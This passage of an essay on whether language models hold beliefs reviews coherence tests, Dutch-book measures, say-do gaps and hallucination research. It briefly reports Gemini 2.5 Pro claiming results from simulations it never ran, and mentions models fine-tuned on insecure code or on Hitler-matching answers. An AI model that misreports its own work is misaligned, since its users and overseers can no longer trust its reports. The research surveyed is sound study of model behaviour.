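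Shanahan also thinks the finished product matters more than how developers made it, but draws a sceptical conclusion. Suppose half the country adores a politician called Boris Frump and half despises him. Asked to complete "Boris Frump is a", a pretrained model might produce praise or an obscenity with equal probability. After raters have rewarded neutral replies, it produces "a well-known politician". Hofweber and colleagues see a new standard of correctness here, but Shanahan sees the same kind of model with slightly skewed probabilities, as if developers had added a large pile of text that the raters liked to its training data.

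Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters are a problem for them as well. A rater can reward only what she believes to be true. If the real standard is her approval, then a model that gives each person the answer that person likes may meet that standard perfectly, even when its answers contradict each other.

### Why a truth-seeker's credences should add up

Hofweber and colleagues extend their argument to degrees of belief, or credences, which they define by comparing how likely a model is to assent to a proposition with how likely it is to dissent. To argue that credences should obey the laws of probability, they rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce (1998) that concerns accuracy, rather than the more familiar argument that a bookmaker could use bets to exploit a believer whose credences break those laws.

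The proof needs a penalty for being far from the truth. For each proposition, take the difference between the credence, c, and the truth value, v, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Then square the differences and add them up:

B = (v₁ − c₁)² + (v₂ − c₂)² + … + (vₙ − cₙ)²

This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that the bridge opened before 1900 and 0.45 that it didn't. These add up to 1.15. Subtracting 0.075 from each gives 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1.

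| Credences | Score if it opened before 1900 | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.45 | 0.293 | 0.793 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

The second pair of credences does better whatever the truth about the bridge. Joyce showed that credences have a rival like this if and only if they break the laws of probability. So anything that aims at the truth has a reason to obey those laws, even if it knows nothing about bridges. A pretrained model has no such reason, because its score depends on the text rather than the truth.

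Hofweber and colleagues do not say that models should *revise* their beliefs rationally, because they think it is unclear what a model's evidence would be. When an engineer edits the weights, the change is not the model's response to anything, although the coherence norms apply to the resulting state. That caution made more sense for models that only answered from memory, because when a chatbot reads a document before answering, the document is an obvious candidate for evidence.

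### A failure or a faithful copy

A working chatbot has been trained both to match text and to be truthful, so two standards apply to it, and they can conflict. If it answers the same question with 1898 in one conversation and 1904 in another, at least one answer is false, but both may correctly match its training text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that an observer who sees only the contradiction can't tell whether the model failed to meet the standards for beliefs or succeeded in reproducing its text.

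They propose controlling the text. If a model were trained only on consistent text, any contradiction in its beliefs would be its own failure. Nobody can check the internet for consistency, so some of the same researchers invented a small world and wrote a corpus about it. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) took people, places and institutions from the database Wikidata and generated clipped sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". For each of 100,000 facts they generated ten sentences, of which at least six gave the right answer and the rest could give a wrong one. They also made some facts probable given others, so that where a person studied helped predict their occupation.

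Other sentences in the corpus labelled a statement as true or false, or joined statements with "and", "or" and "not". A small network with 83 million weights was trained on the whole corpus, about 204 million tokens. A statistical model, built for comparison, counted the evidence in the corpus and calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be.

The network gave the right answer for more than 90% of the facts, but its probabilities differed from the ideal reasoner's by about 0.23 or 0.24 on average. It also broke simple rules. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the network's totals were off by 0.22 on average. Hase and colleagues conclude that it had memorised sentences containing "not", "and" and "or" without learning what those words mean.

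They then trained the network on single new facts. It learned every one, but didn't infer what followed from them. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner then changed its judgement of her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network did not make this change. When a new fact should have changed a second answer in this way, the network got the second answer right 1% of the time.

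Hofweber and colleagues say that the network's probabilities appeared to track the inconsistency in its text, and they think this largely favours the view that rational norms have some effect on models. But a pretrained model is meant to track its text, and this network had only been pretrained. By their own account it was arational, so the result can't show that a norm of rationality affected it.

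The model may also have broken some probability rules by copying the corpus accurately. The true-or-false labels on plain statements were noisy, while the labels on sentences with "not" were always correct. Suppose a statement is labelled "true" 60% of the time and its negation is always labelled "false". A model that copied these frequencies perfectly would give the statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0, although the two should add up to 1.

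So the study supplies the materials for the test but doesn't carry it out. Researchers would need to train networks on several corpora with different amounts of contradiction, reward each network for truthfulness about some subjects, and count its contradictions about the rest. If the networks became about equally consistent regardless of corpus, that would be good evidence that training for truth makes coherence norms apply to them. If their contradictions still rose and fell with those in the corpus, copying would be the better explanation. Hase and colleagues mention that if the copying view is right, and a model is more like a database than an agent, its contradictions are the fault of the people who built it.

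### Witchcraft among the Azande

Anthropologists have long argued about a similar problem. The Azande of central Africa held that witchcraft passes from father to son. Edward Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them, pointed out that if one man was proven to be a witch, every man in his clan should be one too, which the Azande denied. *Zande Sorites* (2014) recounts that the Azande neither changed their beliefs nor tried to defend them, and that Evans-Pritchard called their indifference irrational.

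In *Understanding a Primitive Society*, the philosopher Peter Winch objected that Evans-Pritchard judged magic by a scientific idea of reality without showing that magic is a kind of science. Even if Winch was right, his objection shows only that the practices *may* make sense on their own terms, and someone still has to check whether they do.

*Zande Sorites* offers a simpler diagnosis, that the argument about the clan has the form of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap never leaves something that isn't a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Nearly everyone accepts each step of that argument but rejects the conclusion. If the diagnosis is right, the Azande did the same with the argument about the clan.

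In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) connect such disputes with language models, which are impressive yet behave in apparently irrational ways. They argue that the pragmatic, pluralist approaches social scientists developed for strange behaviour in other cultures are useful for models too, and help to show when it is appropriate to regard behaviour as irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. An interpreter may therefore use non-rational explanations for particular behaviour without giving up rational explanation everywhere.

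Winch's objection applies well to pretrained models. Before calling such a model irrational for completing two texts with different opening dates for a bridge, a critic must show that the model's function is to state when bridges opened, and pretraining gives little reason to think so. The objection applies less well to a chatbot that its developers advertise as a source of facts and train to be accurate, because the developers have themselves adopted the standard the critic applies.

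### Explaining the errors and explaining the successes

Some critics go from explaining a model's errors to judging everything it says. The essay *What Large Language Models Know* argues that hallucinations are a by-product of how these networks work, because their design rests on a theory of meaning that leaves out reference to the world. It adds that even a model's correct statements fall short of justified true belief, the traditional minimum for knowledge.

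Suppose that is all true. A statement can fall short of justified true belief because it lacks justification, but someone who believes a true thing for a bad reason still believes it. It also matters little that the same mechanism produces both the errors and the successes. Human memory reconstructs scenes from fragments, so people sometimes remember things that never happened, but the accurate results are still memories.

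A design-level explanation could replace explanations that appeal to beliefs if it predicted the model's successes at least as well and as easily. "The model writes whatever is likely, given its training text" fits every success, but it yields a prediction only when somebody can say what is likely. The quick way to predict how a model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is to recall who that was and assume that the model will get it right, rather than to survey the internet. This is already taking the intentional stance. Without it, the design-level explanation fits the successes but doesn't help predict them, just as attributing to an apple a desire to reach the ground doesn't help predict its fall.

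More specific accounts of a model's design work better, often on questions where appeals to belief work badly. For example, the order of words in the training text predicts the reversal curse. Dennett's retreat to the design stance is right in such cases. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and urge researchers to look for more explanations of this sort. They argue that assuming that models work like humans, for example that they must reason in natural language, is often useful but may hold the field back.

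New successes are the hardest to explain by copying. Quanta Magazine describes how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. No text contained the solution, so its frequency in the training text can't explain the model's success. A design-level account would have to explain how the network gets from one step to another that follows from it, and that explanation might turn out to be a description of reasoning.

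Proofs are better evidence of inference than of belief, though. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one can work this out without any beliefs about squirgles. Shanahan, who gives this example, concedes that it is harder to deny that models reason than to deny that they believe. According to *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, researchers studying whether models' working notes are faithful have made little attempt to distinguish rational inference from other ways of reaching a decision.

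Another possibility is that language models think, but not rationally. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued from considerations of rationality that language models do not think. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that this argument fails, and that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as when a mention of salt brings pepper to mind. Such thinking is arational. It would explain well why leaflet-like wording brings out 1898. Interpretationists could not call the result a belief, however, because nothing has to follow from an association. It is also not obvious how association alone would produce a long proof.

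All this favours explaining some answers by the model's beliefs and others by its design. As with fragments, the interpreter has to divide the *questions* before she sees the answers, separating those where she expects the model to be rational from those where she expects its answers to reflect its training instead.

### The copyist and the register

The copying account works well for the date of the bridge. If the thirteen replies divide by style, it fits all of them without attributing any belief about the date to the model.

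The sceptic's explanation works less well if the model's answers about Queen Victoria follow whichever date it has just written. The training text did not cover whether she could have crossed the bridge, so the sceptic has to add that the model draws consequences from the date. A model that does this is using the date as a premise, which is much of what the interpreter meant by a belief, even if it lasts for only one conversation.

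The interpreter could also show the model the county's register. If the model aimed at the truth, it should then say 1904 as readily in a leaflet as in an exam, and the register should influence its answer more than an anonymous comment giving the same date. A model that copied styles would go back to 1898 as soon as the question sounded like a leaflet.

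## How incoherent current models are

The thirteen answers about the bridge conflict, so the interpreter considered several readings of them. Which reading suits current models depends on how often their answers conflict, how far apart the conflicting answers are, and how much of the conflict comes from how researchers ask.

The readings also lead to different predictions. If one believer gives noisy answers, averaging many repetitions should remove most of the incoherence. If the believer is divided, averaging won't help much, but sorting the answers by wording or task should help, as should asking the questions together in one conversation. If each conversation has its own believer, answers should be consistent within conversations but conflict between them. The view that there are no beliefs is compatible with any of these results, which makes it hard to refute but also means that few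 results support it.

### From replies to credences

Hofweber and colleagues infer a model's credence from the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Suppose someone asks the model whether p is true. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and let ds(p) be the total for replies that dissent. The minimal assent measure is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

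The calculation leaves out replies that neither assent nor dissent. For example, a model asked whether the bridge opened before 1900 might give assenting replies a probability of 0.56, dissenting replies 0.14, and replies like "Which bridge do you mean?" the remaining 0.30. Its credence that the bridge opened before 1900 is then 0.56/0.70, or 0.8. If asked whether the bridge opened in 1900 or later, the model might give assenting replies 0.28 and dissenting replies 0.42, so its credence in that claim would be 0.4.

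The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. A bookmaker can sell the model one ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the bridge opened before 1900, and another for 0.40 that pays 1 if it didn't. Both prices are fair by the model's own credences. Together the bets form a Dutch book, because the model pays 1.20 and collects 1 whatever the date was, losing 0.20. The credences are also less accurate than 0.7 and 0.3 would be, whether or not the bridge opened before 1900. Their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.20 if it did and 1.00 if it didn't, compared with 0.18 and 0.98 for credences of 0.7 and 0.3.

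Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a model's incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit staked. In the bridge example, the bookmaker makes 0.20 on two tickets, so the measure is 0.10. They prove that this profit equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In the example, the nearest coherent set is 0.7 and 0.3, and each answer has to change by 0.10.

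The minimal assent measure is awkward for a model that writes working notes, because the probability of a "yes" then depends on the content of the notes. Most of the recent tests instead have the model state a probability as a number.

### Goldstein's guarantee

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word must be incoherent, whatever its size, so testing is hardly needed. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the system is unsure which of three forecasts comes next.

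| Forecast | Network's probability for it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent. If the software always picks the most likely reply, the model will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, as in the first forecast. But the second and third forecasts, which have a combined probability of 0.6, both give "A or B" 30%, so the model will answer 30% for "A or B". With bets that pay $100, it would buy a bet on A for $30, buy one on B for $40 and sell one on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. Drawing replies at random makes things worse, since the model may follow a different forecast each time.

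A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts, giving A a 21% chance, B 25%, and "A or B" 46%, which is the sum of the two. Goldstein explains the incoherence by saying that picking the most likely description of an answer is a different task from working out the best answer.

Preferences can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking tea, coffee, juice, and 0.2 to each of three others: coffee, juice, tea; juice, tea, coffee; and juice, coffee, tea. It will then choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for every swap and keep bringing it back to the drink it started with.

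Goldstein thinks this is a serious problem for interpretationists. We can describe a person as mostly rational, with some noise or a few known biases. He argues that a next-word predictor's lapses are neither noise nor known biases, because its token probabilities explain both its lapses and its successes.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The network's probabilities must fit the meanings of sentences, so that its answer about "A or B" reflects its answers about A and about B. It must spread its probability across forecasts, with none having more than half. And the questions must come in separate conversations, because Goldstein accepts that a model that can see its earlier answers may be coherent.

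He sets aside the training that follows pretraining as irrelevant, but that training could make the second assumption false. He expects uncertainty because human text is varied, so a good predictor of it has to spread its probability across different continuations. But reinforcement learning rewards replies that score well. If developers reward accurate forecasts, the best reply to "How likely is A?" is 21%, and training will push probability towards it. A model that writes notes can also calculate the average, as the person does. Even when a network starts out undecided, it may settle on an answer before it replies. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents choosing between left, right, up and down changed their preferred move six times on average before committing to one.

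Notes don't guarantee coherence, since two runs can reach different conclusions. But for models trained in this way, we have to find the amount of incoherence by measurement rather than proof.

### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

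The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a set of answers coherent would typically require moving no answer by more than about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but at least one answer by about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though more coherent models were generally more accurate.

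How common incoherence is depends on the threshold. GPT-OSS-120B offered a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, but a profit of at least 0.01 on only six.

Little of this incoherence came from random sampling. Andrews and Sarkar put every question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of them. Averaging the repetitions therefore improved coherence only modestly. The repeated answers also count against Goldstein's mechanism as the main cause, since a network that spread its probability over several numbers would have given different answers across the repetitions.

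The answers became less coherent when the user added irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of having had coffee that morning. Incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism or reported a gut feeling of around 70%. Such a remark can cause incoherence if it pulls every answer the same way. If it raises a 30% forecast to 35% and leaves the 70% forecast for the opposite event unchanged, the two add up to 105%. Some remarks increased the profit about tenfold, but only from a fifth of a point to about two points.

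Incoherence also rose when the prompt included useful information, such as the company's name or a news headline, and when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Someone who thinks the model's beliefs are fragmented could say that each added detail activates a different set of beliefs, but she would have to predict which details do so and in which direction the answers shift. Until she does, these shifts are about as consistent with a model that has no beliefs as with one whose beliefs are divided.

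### Asking everything at once

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with forecasts about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested each of three rules with ten scenarios. The probabilities of a full set of alternatives must add up to 1. A film can't be more likely to score at least 95% in reviews than at least 90%. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

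When each question had its own conversation, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions shared one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These are shares of scenarios, so they don't show how large the gaps were.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting common representation to apply them to. Philosophers who hold that each conversation has its own believer predicted roughly this. Those who hold that a model's beliefs are fragmented can say that the fragments merge when the questions are asked together. The models may also just be doing arithmetic on their earlier answers. A model that has just written that France has a 30% chance of winning needs only subtraction to answer 70% for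 France not winning, even if it had no opinion beforehand.

Goldstein compares a model like this to a "resolute" chooser, someone with circular preferences who sticks to whatever she chose first. An interpreter could test the comparison by changing the order of the questions. If the model always keeps its first answer and fits the later ones to it, the consistency comes from the transcript. If the answers are much the same in any order, they probably reflect something that was in the model before the conversation.

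Models are also better at giving probabilities that add up than at learning from evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave models the exact probabilities linking each class to the results of six experiments, and asked them to identify a protein's class. Without working notes, every model ended up giving the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With notes, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner.

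A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

Filbry and colleagues also used a game of twenty questions to test whether a model's final opinion about the hidden animal matched what its own probability estimates for each answer implied. With notes, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. An interpreter who forbids notes is therefore testing something like snap judgement, and should expect less coherence. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check, which compared models' conclusions about four fixed hypotheses with what the models' own starting probabilities and estimates implied.

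Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the Dutch-book profit as a reward in training, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as both a training objective and a definition of understanding. But understanding must involve more than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Gaps that survive rewording

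Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a harder rule. In one item, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Some newspapers are careful and others careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. The correct probability that one paper, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The chance of closure must therefore be

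0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate call. A model can get every number wrong and still pass, as long as its direct answer about the plant matches the answer its other numbers imply. He measured the gap between these two answers in log-odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near one half.

He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that come and go with the wording from gaps that persist.

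| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Potash calculated the columns in different ways and from different sets of questions, so you can compare numbers within a column but not between columns. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. On the ordinary scale, the average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Opus.

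GLM and Gemini have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings would shrink them, as the noise view predicts. Gemini's gaps scatter just as much, but around nonzero values that averaging would leave in place. Those values also vary from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them.

Some of what Potash calls noise may be division, however. He asked each wording only once, so the variation across wordings combines the effects of wording and chance. A divided believer whose credence depended on the phrasing would look noisy in this table. Separating division from noise would require asking each wording many times.

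Potash found almost no incoherence when the model only had to calculate from stated numbers about a single hidden cause. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with hardly any gap. The two most coherent models wrote the shortest notes, and when one wording of a question led to longer notes than another, coherence did not detectably change.

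### Ambiguity and indifference

Many tests treat any variation in a model's answers as incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) points out that a coherent model's answers will also vary if the question has several reasonable readings or the model is indifferent between the answers. It cites an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so some of its earlier variation may have been indifference.

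They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously right answer. In one, a user who has had four beers in two hours and feels fine asks whether it's all right to drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a second model sorted the replies into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. From this they calculated an effective number of positions, which is 2 for an even split between two positions and about 1.2 for a split of 19 to 1.

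Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. Each model held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring incoherence, so a model can score well and still be incoherent. They also concede that the questions they consider clear-cut tend to be the ones developers train models to answer well.

They tested framing separately with 20 factual questions, each in a neutral version and two others. In one question, the user asks whether driving barefoot is illegal in the United States, and in the other two versions also offers a tip or makes a threat. Unlike Potash, they collected 20 replies to each version to separate the effect of framing from chance. Each of the sixteen models held a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Where replies did split appreciably, most of the splitting across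 all the models tested occurred within a single framing. This favours noise over division, at least for easy questions.

The result agrees with Smolin and Wilder, who found that framing hardly affected the strongest models' decisions. It is also compatible with the phone battery effect, since a forecast can move by two points without changing a yes to a no.

Some models did fail badly. GPT-4.1 answered "Who are you? Describe yourself" the same way 20 times, but after training on insecure code, it gave five incompatible identities. It also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so incompetence may explain part of the problem. Other researchers had trained a version on harmless-looking answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and described the result as adopting a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that this version was just as likely to answer "Hitler"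 when a user asked "Who am I?" A persona that believed it was Hitler would not do that, so the coherence constraint rules out attributing that belief, even though a few well-chosen questions had seemed to support it.

A score based on single tries can also hide whether a strong model's errors are random or repeated. If a model is right 97% of the time on a set of easy questions and its errors are random, it will answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. If it fails the same few questions every time, requiring five correct answers will hardly lower its score. A drop to 86% would therefore suggest noise more than fixed false beliefs, though if the wording changed between tries, mistakes that depended on the wording could produce the same drop.

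### The random share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, appear to contradict the finding that strong models are fairly coherent. They divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is its tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter among its answers. They define error-incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance)

Researchers have measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that is random. They typically collected at least 30 answers to each question or task in science, general knowledge, programming and safety, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The random share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models had a smaller random share on easy questions but tended to have a larger one on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

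Graham and colleagues object that a share of error is a poor measure of how inconsistent a model is. Using the released code, they scored a model that answers a question correctly eight times and incorrectly once. Its error-incoherence is 1.000, the maximum, because its only error differs from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125. A model that becomes more accurate can therefore score as more incoherent even while it contradicts itself less. Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the raw data for three families of models on the hardest general-knowledge questions. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

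The objection is convincing about model size, but it doesn't explain the trend with longer reasoning as easily, because Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more random errors, although accuracy was similar. Potash found no such trend, but he measured agreement between probabilities rather than scatter among answers.

A high random share of error doesn't by itself make a model hard to interpret. The model that is right eight times out of nine can easily be interpreted charitably as believing the right answer and occasionally slipping, and the model with the low score can just as easily be interpreted as believing a falsehood. Neither result suggests that beliefs are absent. An even spread of answers over all the options would suggest that, but the random share can't distinguish an even spread from an occasional slip.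 Graham and colleagues show that three answers for each of three options score 0.940, slightly less than the model with one slip.

### What models say and what they do

Coherence also requires a believer's statements to fit its actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues gave models four medical tasks, about heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in infants. They tested GPT-5 (with a lot of reasoning and with very little), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models stated the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

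The main test checks whether a model uses information that it doesn't report. Suppose a model states a 30% risk for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated probabilities left out. All 16 combinations of model and task showed this pattern, though the effect was usually small. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict who was ill, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error by about 5% for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and by about 15% for Llama.

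A second test measured whether higher stated probabilities went with more decisions suited to a sick patient. The relation was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and inconclusive in six, and it did not hold in one, Llama on fever. Yamin and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier study by Pal and colleagues, who checked only whether models' bets went in the same direction as their stated beliefs.

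This leak could come from a divided believer, in which one fragment governs diagnoses and another governs reports. It could also come from rounding, since a model that reports only round numbers will state 30% whether it treats a patient as a 26% risk or a 34% risk. The sceptic can say that the diagnosis and the report come from the same text by partly different routes, but then has to explain why they match as well as they do.

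The models that did well on these tests were not reliably the ones whose probabilities obeyed a rule like the one Potash used. A model's statements can match its actions even when the probabilities behind both fail to add up. This is a problem for an interpreter who wants to measure rationality with one score, because Lewis's Rationalization constraint concerns the match with action, while the coherence constraint also covers whether the probabilities add up.

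### The human comparison

These figures would be more informative alongside comparable human figures, but few exist. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether earlier models' judgments followed the rules of probability and how much they varied when repeated. The judgments were often incoherent, and their deviations from the rules resembled people's. As with people, repeated judgments varied most for events of moderate probability and least for events that seemed nearly certain or nearly impossible.

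People often rate a combination of claims as more likely than one of its parts, but newer models don't all share this pattern. In Potash's test, Haiku and DeepSeek showed a similar tendency, giving claims with several parts a higher probability than their own other answers implied. Gemini tended to give such claims a lower probability than its other answers implied.

Goldstein suggests that a model might fit the ordinary picture of a believer if it is coherent as often as people are. Nobody can yet apply that standard properly, because Potash, Graham and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar didn't put their questions to people. A fair comparison would be difficult because a model in a new conversation can't see its earlier answers, while a person who has just given the plant a 30% chance of closing will remember that when asked the next question. Researchers would have to spread the questions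 over weeks, or ask so many that people lost track of their answers. People tested this way might easily contradict themselves by more than the two percentage points that separate the best models' answers.

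## Hallucination and the presumption of true belief

A model's probabilities could be perfectly consistent even if nearly all its beliefs were false. The other half of charity, the truth constraint, requires an interpreter to treat her subject's beliefs as mostly true, and invented facts seem to challenge it directly. Suppose she asks the model for a source for the bridge's opening date. It replies that R. Ellwood's article "Iron Bridges of the Lower Valley" (1974) gives 1898. No such article exists, and she can find no evidence that R. Ellwood does. If models do this often, can she still presume that most of their beliefs are true?

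### What "mostly true" can mean

"Mostly" suggests a count, but beliefs don't come in countable units. Someone who believes that a bridge is less than a kilometre long presumably also believes that it is less than two kilometres long, less than three, and so on without end. False beliefs multiply in the same way. If the model believes that Ellwood's article exists, it also believes that Ellwood had published something by 1975, by 1976 and by every later year. Because both lists are endless, we can't calculate what proportion of the model's beliefs are true.

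Davidson admitted in 1983 that there was probably no useful way to count beliefs, and suggested instead that we speak of a presumption in favour of any belief that coheres with a significant mass of others.

On that version, the presumption of truth is much stronger for some beliefs than for others. The belief that bridges carry people across things supports a great many others, so by Davidson's argument about guns, an interpreter can hardly deny that the model has it and still say that the model has beliefs about bridges. A belief about an article's title supports almost no others, so the model could be wrong about every article written on this bridge and still have beliefs about the bridge.

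Invented answers also tend to draw on a lot of truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One named a thesis on boosting and online algorithms, another a thesis on algebraic methods in machine learning at Harvard, and the third one on learning and playing games at MIT. All three got the title and year wrong, but each gave a believable topic for a computer scientist, and the universities they named are real and award doctorates.

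Errors about things in plain view are more worrying, because the truth constraint is strongest there. For a chatbot, the text of the question is the closest equivalent to the linguist's rabbit. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten separate trials, it answered two or three, and other models gave answers as high as seven. This is probably because the network receives the word as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so the letters are not in plain view for it as they are for a reader. DeepSeek-R1, which writes working notes, spelled the word out and counted one. An interpreter who applies the truth constraint to a model therefore has to work out what is in plain view for the model before deciding which errors are serious.

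### One-off facts

Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect invented details from a pretrained model, even one whose training text contains no errors. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. Any pretrained network can take this test, if we count it as accepting every statement whose probability is above a certain cutoff. They prove that the network's own rate of false statements must then satisfy

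error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable replies to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the network is, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a network gets 15% of the test wrong on birthdays, we should expect it to write a false birthday at least about 29% of the time.

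A network will do badly on this test when a fact follows no pattern and the text seldom mentions it. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for these facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

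This comes close to the distinction that Davidson's argument makes, since facts that many texts repeat are often facts that many other beliefs depend on. References are an exception. People mention published work in many places, so models should be fairly reliable on titles, but they have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

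The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly, so pretraining doesn't produce one. Whether a finished chatbot invents things depends heavily on whether its later training taught it to abstain.

### Hard questions, with and without a way out

Recent figures mostly come from tests of obscure knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. One of its 6,000 questions, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

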